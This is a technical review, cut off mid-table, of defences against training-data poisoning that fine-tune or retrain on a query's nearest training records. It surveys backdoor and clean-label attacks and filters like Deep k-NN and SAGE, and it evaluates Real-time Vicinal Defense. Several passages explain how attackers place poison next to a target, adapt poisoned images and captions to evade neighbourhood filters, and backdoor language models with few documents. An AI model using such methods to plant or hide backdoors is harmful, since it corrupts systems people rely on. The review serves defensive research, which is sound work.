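# Fine-tuning or retraining on similar training records as a defence against data poisoning

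## Data poisoning and predictions made from similar records

Data poisoning means inserting, altering or deleting training records to change what a model later predicts. In one defence, the defender waits for a query, finds the few training records most similar to it, trains a model on them, and then predicts. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to fit the records. The defender can fine-tune a model already trained on the whole training set, or retrain, which means training a new model on the similar records alone. Both ideas are decades old as ways to make predictions more accurate, but their use against poisoning is recent and few researchers have tried it. Much of the relevant evidence therefore comes from work with other aims and may not carry over.

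### What an attacker does with training records

Xu, Wu and Lian (2024), in *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense*, give the example of an advertiser on a short-video service who registers fake accounts and uses them to rate particular videos, so that the advertisements look popular. The service trains its recommendation model on its table of users and ratings, so the next training run includes the fake rows even though the advertiser never broke into the system.

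A targeted attack is meant to change the model's predictions on chosen items or inputs while leaving the rest as they were. An indiscriminate attack, also called an "untargeted" or "availability" attack, is meant to make the model worse overall. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), cites an early case in which researchers fed a spam filter "spam" messages full of words from legitimate mail, so that the filter began to reject legitimate mail too. Operators can usually see such damage in their ordinary accuracy figures. A targeted attack barely changes those figures, and NIST calls targeted attacks notoriously challenging to defend against.

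A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a set pattern, called the trigger. In BadNets, the first attack of this kind, the attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained model then assigns that class to any image with the patch. Papers differ on whether backdoors count as data poisoning. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classes them as one form of it, as NIST does. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) keeps "data poisoning" for attacks that affect predictions on clean inputs and treats backdoors separately. The wider sense is more convenient, since the attacker tampers with the same training set either way.

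Attacks also differ in which part of a record they change. The crudest attacks flip labels. Clean-label attacks leave the label alone and alter the input, which is realistic wherever someone other than the attacker does the labelling. NIST gives the example of malware files that attackers submit to a threat-intelligence platform and that antivirus tools then label. One clean-label technique, the feature collision, matters especially for a defence built on similarity. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the attacker perturbs training inputs until the model's internal representation of them is close to that of the target input. The model then associates the target with the poisoned records' class. A defender who searches for the target's nearest neighbours in that same representation may well retrieve the poisoned records first.

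### The threat model

Suppose the training set holds *n* records and the attacker can poison up to *e* of them. Jia and colleagues make the count exact. If *D* is the clean set and *D′* the set after the attack, the poisoning size is

S(*D*, *D′*) = max{|*D*|, |*D′*|} − |*D* ∩ *D′*|,

which is the smallest number of modifications, additions and removals that turns one set into the other. With 1,000 clean records, altering three gives 1,000 − 997 = 3, adding three gives 1,003 − 1,000 = 3, and deleting three gives 1,000 − 997 = 3. A count says more than a percentage here, because an attacker may not need more poison for a larger training set: Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents could backdoor language models of very different sizes.

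The defender controls the training code and still has the training set when the query arrives, but does not know which records are false. Requiring the training set excludes anyone who received a finished model without its data. Requiring control of the training code excludes the setting in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), where a tax authority buys a fraud detector from an outside company that has planted a backdoor in it.

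Xu and colleagues assume that the defender owns the recommender and has all its data, but knows neither the attack algorithm nor the items it promotes. The attacker knows the data and the model's structure and parameters, and adds fake users amounting to about 3% of the original number, or roughly 180 for a dataset with 6,040 users. Each fake user can submit no more ratings than the average real user, because more would set off an anomaly detector. The attacker wants five target items to be among those with the highest predicted scores.

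An attacker who knows every parameter of the model may still ignore the defence and choose the poison as though the model were going to answer directly. An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind, so against a defence that retrieves neighbours, it would also target the retrieval.

### Why protect one prediction at a time

An alternative is to filter the data before training, but each filter relies on the poison having a recognisable mark and misses poison without it. The filters that *SAGE* (2026) uses for comparison include Deep *k*-NN, EPIC and Activation Clustering. Deep *k*-NN flags a record whose label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. EPIC drops records whose gradients (the changes to the model's weights computed from each record) stand apart from the others. Activation Clustering splits each class in two and flags the smaller group, assuming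 that poisoned records cluster together. NIST judges that such cleaning works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks.

Xu and colleagues studied the difficulty of telling fake users from real ones in recommenders. They ran two attacks on a film-rating dataset, took the model's internal vector for each user, and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. The fake users were mixed in with the real ones. This suggests that a filter strict enough to catch the fake users would also remove real ones, but doesn't prove it, since points that overlap in a two-dimensional projection can still be separable in the original space. The overlap still explains why someone might give up on telling the two apart.

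A defender could instead repair the trained model. NIST lists pruning, retraining and fine-tuning as repairs for backdoors, but these are used after a defender has detected something. An earlier proof shows that an attacker can, in some cases, plant a backdoor that no defender can detect without breaking standard cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues build on this proof and propose removing backdoors without looking for them. A global mitigator returns a whole clean model, while a local mitigator takes a single input and returns only the label that a clean model would give it. Local mitigation can be much more efficient.

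The same distinction applies here, but the guarantees do not, because the local methods of Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the true labels nearly follow a linear or polynomial function, and they retrieve no training records. Xu and colleagues make a similar argument on practical grounds. Making a recommender robust for every possible user would take more data and a more expressive model than anyone has, but making it robust around the user currently awaiting a recommendation is much easier.

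The same locality can also help the attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that randomised smoothing, which combines a model's answers at many points around an input, fails against backdoors because an attacker who has chosen the input can corrupt the whole region around it. For this reason, their own methods query the model at random points spread over the population. Their argument is about querying a model, but the same concern applies to retrieving records. If the attacker knows which input to attack and can place *e* false records close to it, a defender who retrieves fewer than *e* neighbours may retrieve only false records.

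Xu and colleagues, by contrast, expect malicious users, who are already rare in the whole dataset, to be even rarer among any one user's neighbours. This is fairly plausible for their problem, because an advertiser who wants to reach many users has to spread the fake accounts around. It is much less plausible when the attacker cares about a single input.

### The common procedure

Methods of this family share five steps.

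1. An encoder φ, a function that turns a record into a vector, maps the query *x* to φ(*x*).
2. The defender retrieves the neighbourhood *N*(*x*), the *k* training records whose vectors lie closest to φ(*x*).
3. The defender trains on *N*(*x*) and obtains weights θₓ that belong to this query only.
4. The model with weights θₓ predicts the answer for *x*.
5. The defender discards θₓ, and the next query starts afresh.

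*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) traces the idea of predicting from similar records from locally weighted regression in the 1970s, through local learning in the 1990s, to a combination of nearest neighbours and support vector machines in the 2000s. The motive throughout was model capacity, since a model that has to handle every possible input must compromise. A simple model can still be accurate if it only has to handle the current input. For example, a set of local linear fits can follow a strongly curved function.

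*Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models* (Hardt and Sun, 2023) is a modern, large-scale version of this method. Hardt and Sun indexed about 210 million text sequences, retrieved the 50 nearest to each test text, and took one gradient step (a single small adjustment of the weights) on each full-length chunk of retrieved text. The error measure fell by about 20%, and most of the gain came from the first 20 neighbours. *Specialization after Generalization* (2025) applies the same idea to images, changing only the network's last layer. Both papers' results concern accuracy without an attacker. They show that a few steps on a small neighbourhood can change a large model appreciably, which the defence needs, but the change may not move the model away from what an attacker planted.

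The two forms of the defence differ at step 3. Local fine-tuning starts from the global model, which was trained on the whole, possibly poisoned set, so any false records have already affected its weights. Fine-tuning on similar records then has to undo that effect. Real-time Vicinal Defense, the method of Xu and colleagues, works this way. Local retraining starts from weights that have not been trained on any of the records, so poisoned records can affect them only if the defender retrieves those records.

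However, if the defender trained the encoder on the poisoned set, false records can still influence which neighbours are retrieved. If the local model also takes the encoder's vectors as inputs, those records can influence the prediction more directly. The local learning of 1992 already depended partly on the full training set. As Hardt and Sun recount, it trained a network on all the data and then refitted only the last layer on each neighbourhood. Anyone who claims that a retrained local model does not depend on the rest of the training set has to say what data the encoder was trained on.

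Hardt and Sun observe that the initial weights do not affect the optimal solution in linear regression, so fine-tuning and retraining reach the same solution if both run to convergence. The choice between them matters for neural networks, which have many solutions, and whenever training stops after a few steps, as it does in nearly every practical version of local fine-tuning.

Hardt and Sun also restore the original weights after every prediction. They argue that letting the changes accumulate would make sense only if successive queries resembled one another. The reset also helps defend against poisoning, because without it, poisoned records retrieved for one user would still affect predictions for the next.

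### Adapting on training records and adapting on test inputs

Test-time adaptation, in the broad sense, is any change to a model's parameters at prediction time, which includes local fine-tuning. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) defines it as adapting a pre-trained model to unlabelled data during testing, before the model makes predictions. The usual purpose is to handle inputs that differ from the training data, such as photographs taken in worse weather.

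These methods have no labels to learn from, so they must create their own training signal. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes two main ways to do this: adjusting the model so that its outputs become more confident, or treating some of its own predictions as labels. Neither uses the original training data. If poisoning has caused the model to give a wrong answer confidently, both could reinforce the error.

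Adapting a model to test data also lets attackers poison it through that data. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) reports experiments in which malicious inputs significantly degraded the adapting models, even when they made up a small share of the test stream. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) likewise cites studies in which only a few poisoned test samples did substantial damage. When a model keeps adapting online, one person's input can change the answer another person gets.

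Local fine-tuning with a reset uses the query to select training records but does not train on the query itself, and the reset removes any effect the query had on the model, so an attacker cannot use test inputs to corrupt later predictions. However, the defender trains again on data that an attacker may have poisoned to exploit this step, which methods that adapt only on test inputs never do. Success or failure in one setting is therefore poor evidence about the other.

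### Unlearning and its ideal

Xu and colleagues describe their fine-tuning step as unlearning the influence of malicious users. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training set. The ideal result is the model that the same training code would produce if it were run from the beginning on only the remaining records, called the retain set. If *D′* is the poisoned training set and *P* the false records in it, the retain set is *D′* without *P*. Other methods try to approximate the retrained model with less computation.

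*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which concerns poisoned text-summarisation models, uses a baseline that deletes the poisoned samples found by a detector and retrains the model from scratch. The paper treats the result as an upper bound on recovery, though retraining requires significantly more computation. The bound depends on the detector's accuracy, since any poison it misses stays in the retraining data. *TraceGuard* (2026), on filtering poison from multimodal training data, includes a stricter control that removes every poisoned example and keeps every clean one, which only an experimenter who planted the poison can do. Even this control cannot restore true records that an attacker has deleted or overwritten.

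Ordinary unlearning starts with a list of records to forget. In corrective unlearning, which is harder, the defender has identified only some of the harmful records, or none. The local defences face the hardest form of this problem because they identify no record as false. They train on the neighbourhood, which serves as the retain set, and rely on the influence of all other records to fade. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records are false additions and the neighbourhood contains 50 records. The ideal model learns from the 9,900 true records, but fine-tuning pulls the global model towards one that has learned from only those 50, some of which may be false.

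## Choosing the similar training records

Training on 50 retrieved records can only help if most of them are genuine, so a defender needs to estimate how many poisoned ones the search will return. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 training records are poisoned and the neighbourhood size is *k* = 50. If the poison is spread at random, each retrieved record is poisoned with probability 0.01. The neighbourhood then holds 0.5 poisoned records on average, and the probability that it holds none is about 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.61. Only about 1.4% of neighbourhoods hold three or more.

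If the attacker knows the target and places 30 of the 100 false records closer to it than any genuine record, the search returns all 30 plus the 20 nearest genuine records. The neighbourhood is then 60% poison, compared with 1% for the whole training set, and the defender would have done better to train on everything. This is the opposite of what Xu and colleagues expect, which is that malicious users are rarer among a user's neighbours than in the whole dataset.

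The number of poisoned and genuine images near the target matters even for a model that learns from the whole set. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) describes an attack that surrounds its target with poisoned images in the encoder's space. When the attack failed, it was mainly because genuine images of the target's class lay close enough to keep the target correctly classified. Adding more poisoned images made them more likely to outnumber the genuine ones nearby, and the attack success rate rose from 28% with three to about 58% with ten.

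### Exact copies of the target

The closest record to the target that an attacker can add is a copy of it. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tests this on two networks, TabICL and TabPFN, which predict a table row's label from labelled rows supplied with it, called the context. Both networks learned to do this beforehand, mostly on synthetic tables, and neither trains on the context. The results therefore apply to local fine-tuning only by analogy, but they measure how much a single well-placed record can affect a prediction.

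On 30 public datasets, Alparslan replaced one to five of up to 2,400 context rows with copies of the target row carrying the wrong label. One copy flipped 53% of TabICL's previously correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's, and three copies flipped 94% and 97% respectively. Copies with the true label flipped almost no predictions, so the false label caused the effect. Performance on the other test rows hardly changed. TabPFN's final step is a weighted vote over the context rows, and when a single copy flipped a prediction, it received 31% of the weight on average.

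These experiments put the whole table in the context. Alparslan points out that retrieval is certain to select the copy, which then competes with fewer genuine rows, though these are the most similar ones. An exact copy has distance zero from the query in any encoder that uses only the features, so no choice of such an encoder, distance or *k* excludes it.

A duplicate check, which searches the context for exact copies of the query, found every poisoned row in the study and raised a false alarm for 2% of test rows on average. But a false record that differs slightly from the target passes the check and may still be its nearest neighbour. Correctly labelled duplicates also help. Adding a single false copy didn't change the prediction for any of the 17 target rows that had such a duplicate in the context.

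### The encoder

The simplest choice is to compare raw features. They involve no training, so poisoned records cannot corrupt them. This works reasonably well for tables of numbers once the columns are on the same scale, but badly for images, because two photographs with similar pixels often share a background rather than an object.

Raw features do offer some protection against feature collisions. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, write that attack as

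*x*ₚ = arg min over *x* of ‖φ(*x*) − φ(*x*ₜ)‖² + β‖*x* − *x*ᵦ‖²,

where *x*ₜ is the target, *x*ᵦ is an ordinary image from the class the attacker wants, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls the poisoned image towards the target in the encoder's space, while the second keeps it looking like *x*ᵦ. A search by pixels would therefore tend to place the poison near *x*ᵦ and away from the target.

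The global model's own representation, usually the output of its last hidden layer, is more informative. It is already available, and it groups records by the classes that matter for the task. Peri and colleagues found that a neighbourhood in this space usually contains only one or two classes. The weakness of this representation is that the model learned it partly from the poisoned records.

A poisoned encoder can ruin retrieval even if every retrieved record is clean. For example, if a backdoor makes the global model classify any image with a small yellow square as a ship, the last hidden layer will typically map such images close to ships. A defender who uses that layer to encode a photograph of a cat with a yellow square then retrieves 50 genuine ship images. Their labels are all correct and agree with each other, so checking the records reveals nothing wrong. A model retrained on those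 50 images predicts "ship", as does the global model fine-tuned on them.

Alparslan measured something similar inside TabICL, whose representation of the target row depends on the context. Without an attack, an average of 1.1 of the 25 nearest genuine rows carried the wrong label. After one false copy was added to the context, the average was 20.7 for the target rows whose predictions flipped. The false copy was not counted among the 25, so the increase came from the target's representation moving among genuine rows of the wrong class. Alparslan treats this as a by-product of the attack and not as the reason it works, since TabICL's last step does not use the neighbours. A defence that retrieved records in this space would use them. But the poison acted through the context, so the experiment cannot show how often training an encoder on poisoned data has the same effect.

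An encoder trained on other data avoids the problem, provided those data are clean. *SAGE* filters training images by comparing them with a few that an expert has verified. It trains its encoder on CIFAR-100, a public set of small images in 100 classes, and applies it unchanged to other image sets. The encoder is trained to place images of the same class close together, whereas an ordinary classifier learns only to make classes separable by a flat boundary, which may leave similar images far apart. However, an encoder may work poorly on images unlike those it was trained on, such as medical scans if it was trained on everyday photographs.

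The choice of outside encoder can also determine which attacks a defender detects. *TraceGuard*, which filters image-text pairs using publicly available encoders, was rerun with four of them on the same poisoned datasets. Against a backdoor called BadCLIP++, it removed 100% of the poison with one version of the CLIP encoder and 1% with another. Against another backdoor, C² Attack, it removed none with the first version and almost 100% with the second. No encoder was reliably better, so a good result with one encoder against one attack is weak evidence about any other pairing. Public encoders also let attackers compute in advance how close their records will be to the target.

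### The distance

Most methods measure similarity with either Euclidean distance, ‖*u* − *v*‖, or cosine similarity, *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖‖*v*‖), which compares only the directions of two vectors. The vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1, the maximum, but are two units apart. If the encoder scales every vector to length one, then ‖*u* − *v*‖² = 2 − 2cos(*u*, *v*), and both measures return the same neighbours in the same order.

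The choice of distance measure probably matters much less than the choice of encoder. When vectors vary in length, an attacker facing cosine similarity has to match only the target's direction, which is slightly easier than matching both direction and length. Peri and colleagues used Euclidean distance and *SAGE* uses cosine similarity, but the two methods differ in too many other ways for us to tell from their results which measure resists poisoning better.

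A defender may also weight the retrieved records by similarity instead of treating them equally. This usually works well on clean data. Under attack, it gives the most influence to the records closest to the target, and an attacker who can copy the target can always make the poisoned records the closest.

### The number of records

The table below extends the opening example to other values of *k*. Its last column assumes that the remaining 70 poisoned records lie far from the target.

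| *k* | Average number of poisoned records, all 100 spread at random | Probability of none | Poisoned share, 30 placed next to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 100% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 60% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.37 | 30% |
| 200 | 2 | 0.13 | 15% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.01 | 6% |

A small *k* works well against scattered poison, because most neighbourhoods then contain none of it, while a large *k* works well against concentrated poison, because genuine records dilute it. The defender doesn't know which kind of attack to expect. To keep the poison in the minority however the attacker uses *e* false records, *k* must exceed 2*e*, which is 200 in this example. For a plain vote among neighbours, this kind of counting can provide a certificate, which is a proof that the prediction cannot change.

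A larger neighbourhood lowers accuracy and takes more time, since the local model has to fit records that are less similar to the query. Hardt and Sun got most of their gain in language modelling from the first 20 neighbours. If *k* covers the whole training set, the local model is just another global model.

Dilution also works less well for some models than for others. Alparslan trained three conventional models on the same poisoned tables for comparison. A single false copy flipped almost 99% of a random forest's correct predictions and 52% of those of CatBoost, another method built from decision trees. It flipped under 2% for logistic regression, which fits one smooth boundary to all the rows and cannot bend it around a single point. These models were trained on the whole table, but the type of model should also matter when training on a neighbourhood. If the local model is flexible enough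 to fit every record exactly, one false record at the query's position may decide the prediction even when the other 499 are genuine.

### Class balance

The records nearest to a query often all belong to one class, and a model trained only on them learns to give that answer to every input. A defender can instead retrieve a fixed number of records from each class, which also limits how many poisoned records with the same label can be retrieved. With two classes and 25 places for each, the 30 false records in the example fill all 25 places for their class, and the poisoned share falls from 60% to 50%. The improvement is modest because the false records are still the closest to the query.

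Balance matters more when the defender uses neighbours to judge which records are false. Peri and colleagues shrank the target's class in the training data and found that their filter began to fail when that class fell below about 70% of the size of the others, because there were too few genuine neighbours to outnumber the false ones. Repeating the small class's records until all classes were the same size restored nearly perfect protection. Doing this on a neighbourhood also repeats any false records that carry the rare label.

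*SAGE* is similarly sensitive to the choice of clean examples. It wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images when its verified clean examples were drawn evenly from every class. When they were drawn at random, it removed about 1,500 to 2,200, because some classes had hardly any clean examples for comparison.

### Dropping records whose labels disagree

After retrieving the neighbourhood, the defender can still discard suspicious records before training, for example by removing any record whose label differs from that of most of its neighbours. Whether this helps depends on how many neighbours the test uses. In the example, suppose that the genuine records near the target all have its true label, and that the 30 poisoned records lie close together and share a different label. If the test uses 50 neighbours, a poisoned record has 29 poisoned neighbours and 21 genuine ones, so the test keeps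 it. A genuine record beside the target has 30 poisoned neighbours and 20 genuine ones, so the test removes it. With 100 neighbours, a poisoned record has 29 poisoned neighbours and 71 genuine ones, so the test removes the poisoned records.

Deep *k*-NN, the defence that Peri and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies this test to a whole training set before training, and looks for neighbours in the last hidden layer. For example, a clean-label attack on an aeroplane might use images labelled "frog" whose representations lie among those of aeroplanes. If *k* is more than twice the number of poisoned records, most of a poisoned image's *k* nearest neighbours should be labelled "aeroplane" rather than "frog".

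In the original tests, every attack failed against the filter. The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and included only attacks that had succeeded without a defence. Against feature collisions, with 50 poisoned images per attack and *k* = 5,000, the filter removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones. Against the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target instead of colliding with it, the defender filtered a fine-tuning set of 500 images, five of them poisoned. With *k* = 50, the filter removed all 510 poisoned images across 102 attacks and 4.3% of the clean ones. However, the encoder was trained only on clean images, a considerable advantage over a defender whose only encoder comes from the poisoned set.

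Peri and colleagues recommend setting *k* to one to two times the number of records in the largest class. If *k* is smaller, poisoned records in a tight cluster can be each other's nearest neighbours, so their labels match and the filter keeps them. If *k* is much larger, the neighbours include records from other classes, and the filter discards good data. On CIFAR-10 one class is a tenth of the training set, far too much for a local model to train on before each prediction. A defender could use a large *k* to check the labels and a small one to choose the training records.

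The method did less well in later tests. *Bullseye Polytope* confirmed the rule based on twice the number of poisoned records. Setting *k* = 10 stopped its attack completely with five poisoned images but left a 26.5% success rate with ten, which fell to 0.25% only at *k* = 22. The filter mostly failed when the poisoned images outnumbered the genuine images of the target's class. It was also less effective when the target belonged to none of the training classes. For flower photographs in a dataset without flowers, *k* = 50 still left a success rate of 66%, and stopping the attack took a *k* above 150. The attacker in these tests did not know about the filter.

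Gradient matching, an attack on models trained from scratch, chooses poison so that training on it changes the weights in a direction that makes the model misclassify the target. The poisoned records need not lie near the target in any representation, so comparing the labels of neighbouring records is less likely to detect them. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), which introduced the EPIC filter, reports that 21% of gradient-matching attacks succeeded despite Deep *k*-NN.

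*SAGE* retested Deep *k*-NN on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images per attack and *k* equal to the class size, 5,000. The filter found on average between 19 and 219 of the 500, depending on the attack. Since *k* was ten times the number of poisoned images, a *k* too small to outvote them cannot explain the misses. Peri and colleagues had said that the filter needs poisoned images to lie among the target's class in the representation used, and many of these probably did not.

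The attacks nevertheless succeeded in at most 20% of trials after filtering, which suggests that some attacks fail unless most of their poison remains. In one gradient-matching test, filtering removed about 205 of 50,000 images. Attack success fell from 75% to 10%, but ordinary accuracy also fell from 95% to 90%. That is a surprisingly large loss of accuracy for so few images. The filtered models may also have been trained differently, which could explain part of the fall in attack success.

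A defender who has confirmed a few poisoned records can use them as references to find others. *SAGE* uses 20 verified clean images and two verified poisoned ones. For every other training image, it weights these references by their similarity to that image, and removes the image if the poisoned references receive at least half of the weight. On CIFAR-10 it found more than 480 of 500 poisoned images on average and held attack success to 5% or less, while discarding under 2% of the training set. It was less effective against four backdoors, reducing their success rates from 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

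The same comparison could screen a set of retrieved similar records, but an investigator would first have to find a few poisoned ones. *SAGE* also does not test adaptive attacks. An attacker could make the poisoned records unlike one another, so that two confirmed examples would be little help in finding the rest.

### Attacks adapted to neighbourhood agreement

*TraceGuard* includes tests against attackers who know the filter. One of the filter's measures takes an image-text pair, finds the ten most similar images, and averages how closely their captions match the pair's caption. This is Deep *k*-NN's test with captions in place of labels. The filter combines it with other measures, including one that looks for phrases repeated across the dataset.

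To evade the filter, the attacker altered the poisoned images slightly so that their neighbours' captions agreed better, varied the wording of the captions, or did both. The attacker optimised the images on the encoder the filter used. The table gives averages over three training runs for some of these variants.

| Attack and adaptation | Attack success without the filter | Poison removed | Attack success after the filter |
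|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++, original | 87.4% | 100% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++, images altered | 8.8% | 99.7% | 9.4% |
| BadCLIP++, images altered and four wordings | 8.1% | 1% | 10.2% |
| MP-Nav, original | 94.3% | 100% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav, images altered | 3.9% | 75% | 0.8% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, original | 26.5% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, two wordings | 33.9% | 12.7% | 16.5% |

Hiding poisoned records from a test of neighbourhood agreement sometimes weakens the attack. For BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav, altering the images made the attack far less effective even before any filtering. When BadCLIP++ also used four wordings, almost all its poisoned records escaped the filter, but they no longer did much harm. For Text-Guided Backdoor, using two wordings was enough to hide most of the poisoned records, and the attack's average strength didn't fall, though its success varied widely between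 runs.

An attacker may have an easier task against a local defence. *TraceGuard* measured attack success on models trained on the whole filtered dataset, where a few false records must outweigh many genuine ones. Against local retraining, the attacker only needs to get enough false records into one neighbourhood of perhaps 50 records, where those too weak to affect a global model might be strong enough.

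## Fine-tuning the trained model before each prediction

Local fine-tuning starts from the global model, so training on the retrieved records has to overcome the effect of any poisoning on the model's weights. The updates must be large enough to change the attacked prediction without making the model lose what it learned from the other training records. The main attempt to use this approach against poisoning is Real-time Vicinal Defense (RVD), which Xu and colleagues released in September 2023 for recommender systems.

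### How RVD works

The recommender first trains as usual on all the ratings, including those from fake users, and the defender saves the trained parameters. RVD then follows the common procedure for each user *u*, using the model's own vectors as the encoder. It finds the *k* users *i* with the smallest distance ‖*z*ᵤ − *z*ᵢ‖, fine-tunes the model on their ratings, scores the items for *u*, and restores the saved parameters.

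Fine-tuning uses the same procedure and loss as the original training, and *k* is the only extra parameter. All *k* neighbours count equally, however close they are. The algorithm doesn't specify the number of updates, which makes it harder to reproduce. As written, it also includes *u* in the search for neighbours. Since *u* is at distance zero from themselves, with *k* = 12 the model trains on *u*'s own ratings and those of eleven other users.

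Xu and colleagues describe the update as unlearning and support this with a theorem for convex loss functions. They also say RVD is practical because it requires no change to the model's structure or original training.

It isn't obvious how the update demotes a promoted item. In matrix factorisation, the simplest model tested, the predicted rating is the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. The attacks promote unpopular items, which a user's genuine neighbours have probably never rated. If the loss covers only existing ratings, fine-tuning on these neighbours' ratings barely changes the promoted item's vector. The item then falls down the list mainly because the user's vector changes or other items' scores rise. It could drop out of the recommendations even though the fake ratings still affected its vector.

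### What the RVD experiments found

The experiments used four public datasets, three of film ratings (ML-100K, ML-1M and FilmTrust) and Yelp. The models were matrix factorisation (MF), a related factor model called NSVD, and two neural networks, AutoRec and CDAE. Seven existing attacks each promoted five randomly chosen unpopular items.

The main measure was the hit ratio, which is the share of users who see a given promoted item among their top recommendations, excluding users who have already rated it. Each list had 50 recommendations, or 500 on Yelp. Without an attack, the hit ratio was zero. The table averages the published hit ratios over the seven attacks, before and after RVD.

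| Dataset (genuine users) | MF | AutoRec | CDAE | NSVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-100K (943) | 99% → 9% (*k* = 12) | 89% → 4% (*k* = 12) | 67% → 6% (*k* = 12) | 89% → 2% (*k* = 25) |
| ML-1M (6,040) | 99% → 9% (*k* = 12) | 57% → 1% (*k* = 12) | 100% → 3% (*k* = 12) | 30% → 9% (*k* = 70) |
| FilmTrust (796) | 76% → 48% (*k* = 650) | 57% → 8% (*k* = 12) | 53% → 14% (*k* = 12) | 32% → 7% (*k* = 7) |
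| Yelp (14,575) | see below | 100% → 0.1% (*k* = 100) | 100% → 47% (*k* = 200) | 65% → 24% (*k* = 900) |

These are large reductions. The Yelp result for matrix factorisation is missing because the published figures are probably wrong. RVD's seven hit ratios there are identical to the seven accuracy figures that the appendix gives for undefended matrix factorisation on ML-100K, so someone most likely copied the wrong row.

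On both ML datasets, and for all four models, MixInf and MixRand kept the highest hit ratios after RVD, which the averages do not show. Against matrix factorisation on ML-1M, for example, MixInf still reached 56% of users, while five of the other six attacks reached about 1% or fewer. MixInf and MixRand create each fake user by blending the ratings of two users, so their fake users are probably closer to real ones than those of the other attacks. This is what one would expect if RVD fails when fake users get into the neighbourhood. Counting the fake users in each neighbourhood would test this explanation directly. All seven attacks are older than RVD, so none was designed to exploit its search.

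Xu and colleagues suggest that the neural models are easier to defend because they learn better representations of users. That fits the ML-1M results but not CDAE on Yelp, where MixInf still had a hit ratio of 92%. They attribute the good results on ML-100K to its sparse user space, which would leave malicious users far from genuine ones. However, the defence generally did worse on FilmTrust, which has fewer users.

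Each model used one value of *k* per dataset for all attacks, but the values range from 7 to 900 and seem to have been tuned with knowledge of the attacks, which a real defender would not have. On FilmTrust, matrix factorisation used 650 neighbours out of roughly 820 users, including the fake ones, which is too many to count as a neighbourhood. This was the least successful case with usable figures, and the defence had almost no effect on three of the seven attacks. Very large and very small values of *k* both weakened the defence, but results were fairly stable in between.

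### Comparison with other recommender defences

The comparison with other defences covers only matrix factorisation, because those defences were built for it. Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR) trains the model to withstand small harmful changes to its parameters. LTSMF leaves out the ratings the model fits worst, and RMF is a more robust form of matrix factorisation. The table again averages the published hit ratios over seven attacks and omits Yelp.

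| Dataset | No defence | APR | LTSMF | RMF | RVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-1M | 99% | 54% | 55% | 14% | 9% |
| ML-100K | 99% | 78% | 22% | 2% | 9% |
| FilmTrust | 76% | 51% | 36% | 80% | 48% |

RVD had the lowest average only on ML-1M, where it beat every alternative against six of the seven attacks. On the other two datasets, it came first in only four of fourteen comparisons. Xu and colleagues say that RVD came first in over half of all cases in the appendix, which covers those two datasets, but their own table doesn't support this. RVD has the advantage that it can be combined with any of these defences, because it acts after training. Adding it to LTSMF lowered the average hit ratio in most cases.

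Fine-tuning mostly preserved recommendation accuracy, measured by hiding one item per user and checking whether the system recommended it. Averaged over the attacks on ML-1M, accuracy rose from 4.7% to 11.9% for AutoRec and from 7.2% to 8.9% for matrix factorisation, but fell from 15.5% to 13.9% for NSVD. On FilmTrust, it fell by about two percentage points for matrix factorisation.

The gains may come from removing poison or from fitting the model more closely to the current user, and Xu and colleagues mention both explanations. Local learning improves accuracy even without an attacker, so the closer fit quite likely accounts for some of the gain. Their accuracy tables cover only poisoned training sets. Running RVD on clean data would show how much accuracy it adds when there is no poison to remove.

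### Test-time training for language models

Hardt and Sun give much more detail about the update. Their method has the same structure as RVD, but they built it to predict text better and did not test it under attack. They mention data poisoning once, as a direction for future work, and suggest countering it with data "from a trusted data source". RVD has no trusted source and retrieves from the same records that the attacker may have poisoned.

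Their encoder is a language model with 355 million parameters that turns each text into a vector of 1,024 numbers. They trained it for about one pass over the whole text collection, the Pile, and found this important for good retrieval. If the collection were poisoned, this training would expose the encoder to the poison. The vectors take up 810 gigabytes across 180 servers, and a search by Euclidean distance takes 1.35 seconds on average.

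They trained on the neighbours one at a time, starting with the nearest. The reverse order worked significantly worse. Taking repeated steps on a single batch of all the neighbours was much slower and gave no significant improvement. They measured error in bits per byte, which is lower when the model predicts the test text better. The next table shows the error after training on 50 neighbours as a percentage of the original error.

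| Model | All tasks | Computer code (GitHub) | Web pages | Books (BookCorpus2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 82% | 36% | 94% | 102% |
| GPT-2 Large, 774 million | 80% | 26% | 93% | 105% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 96% | 75% | 97% | 101% |

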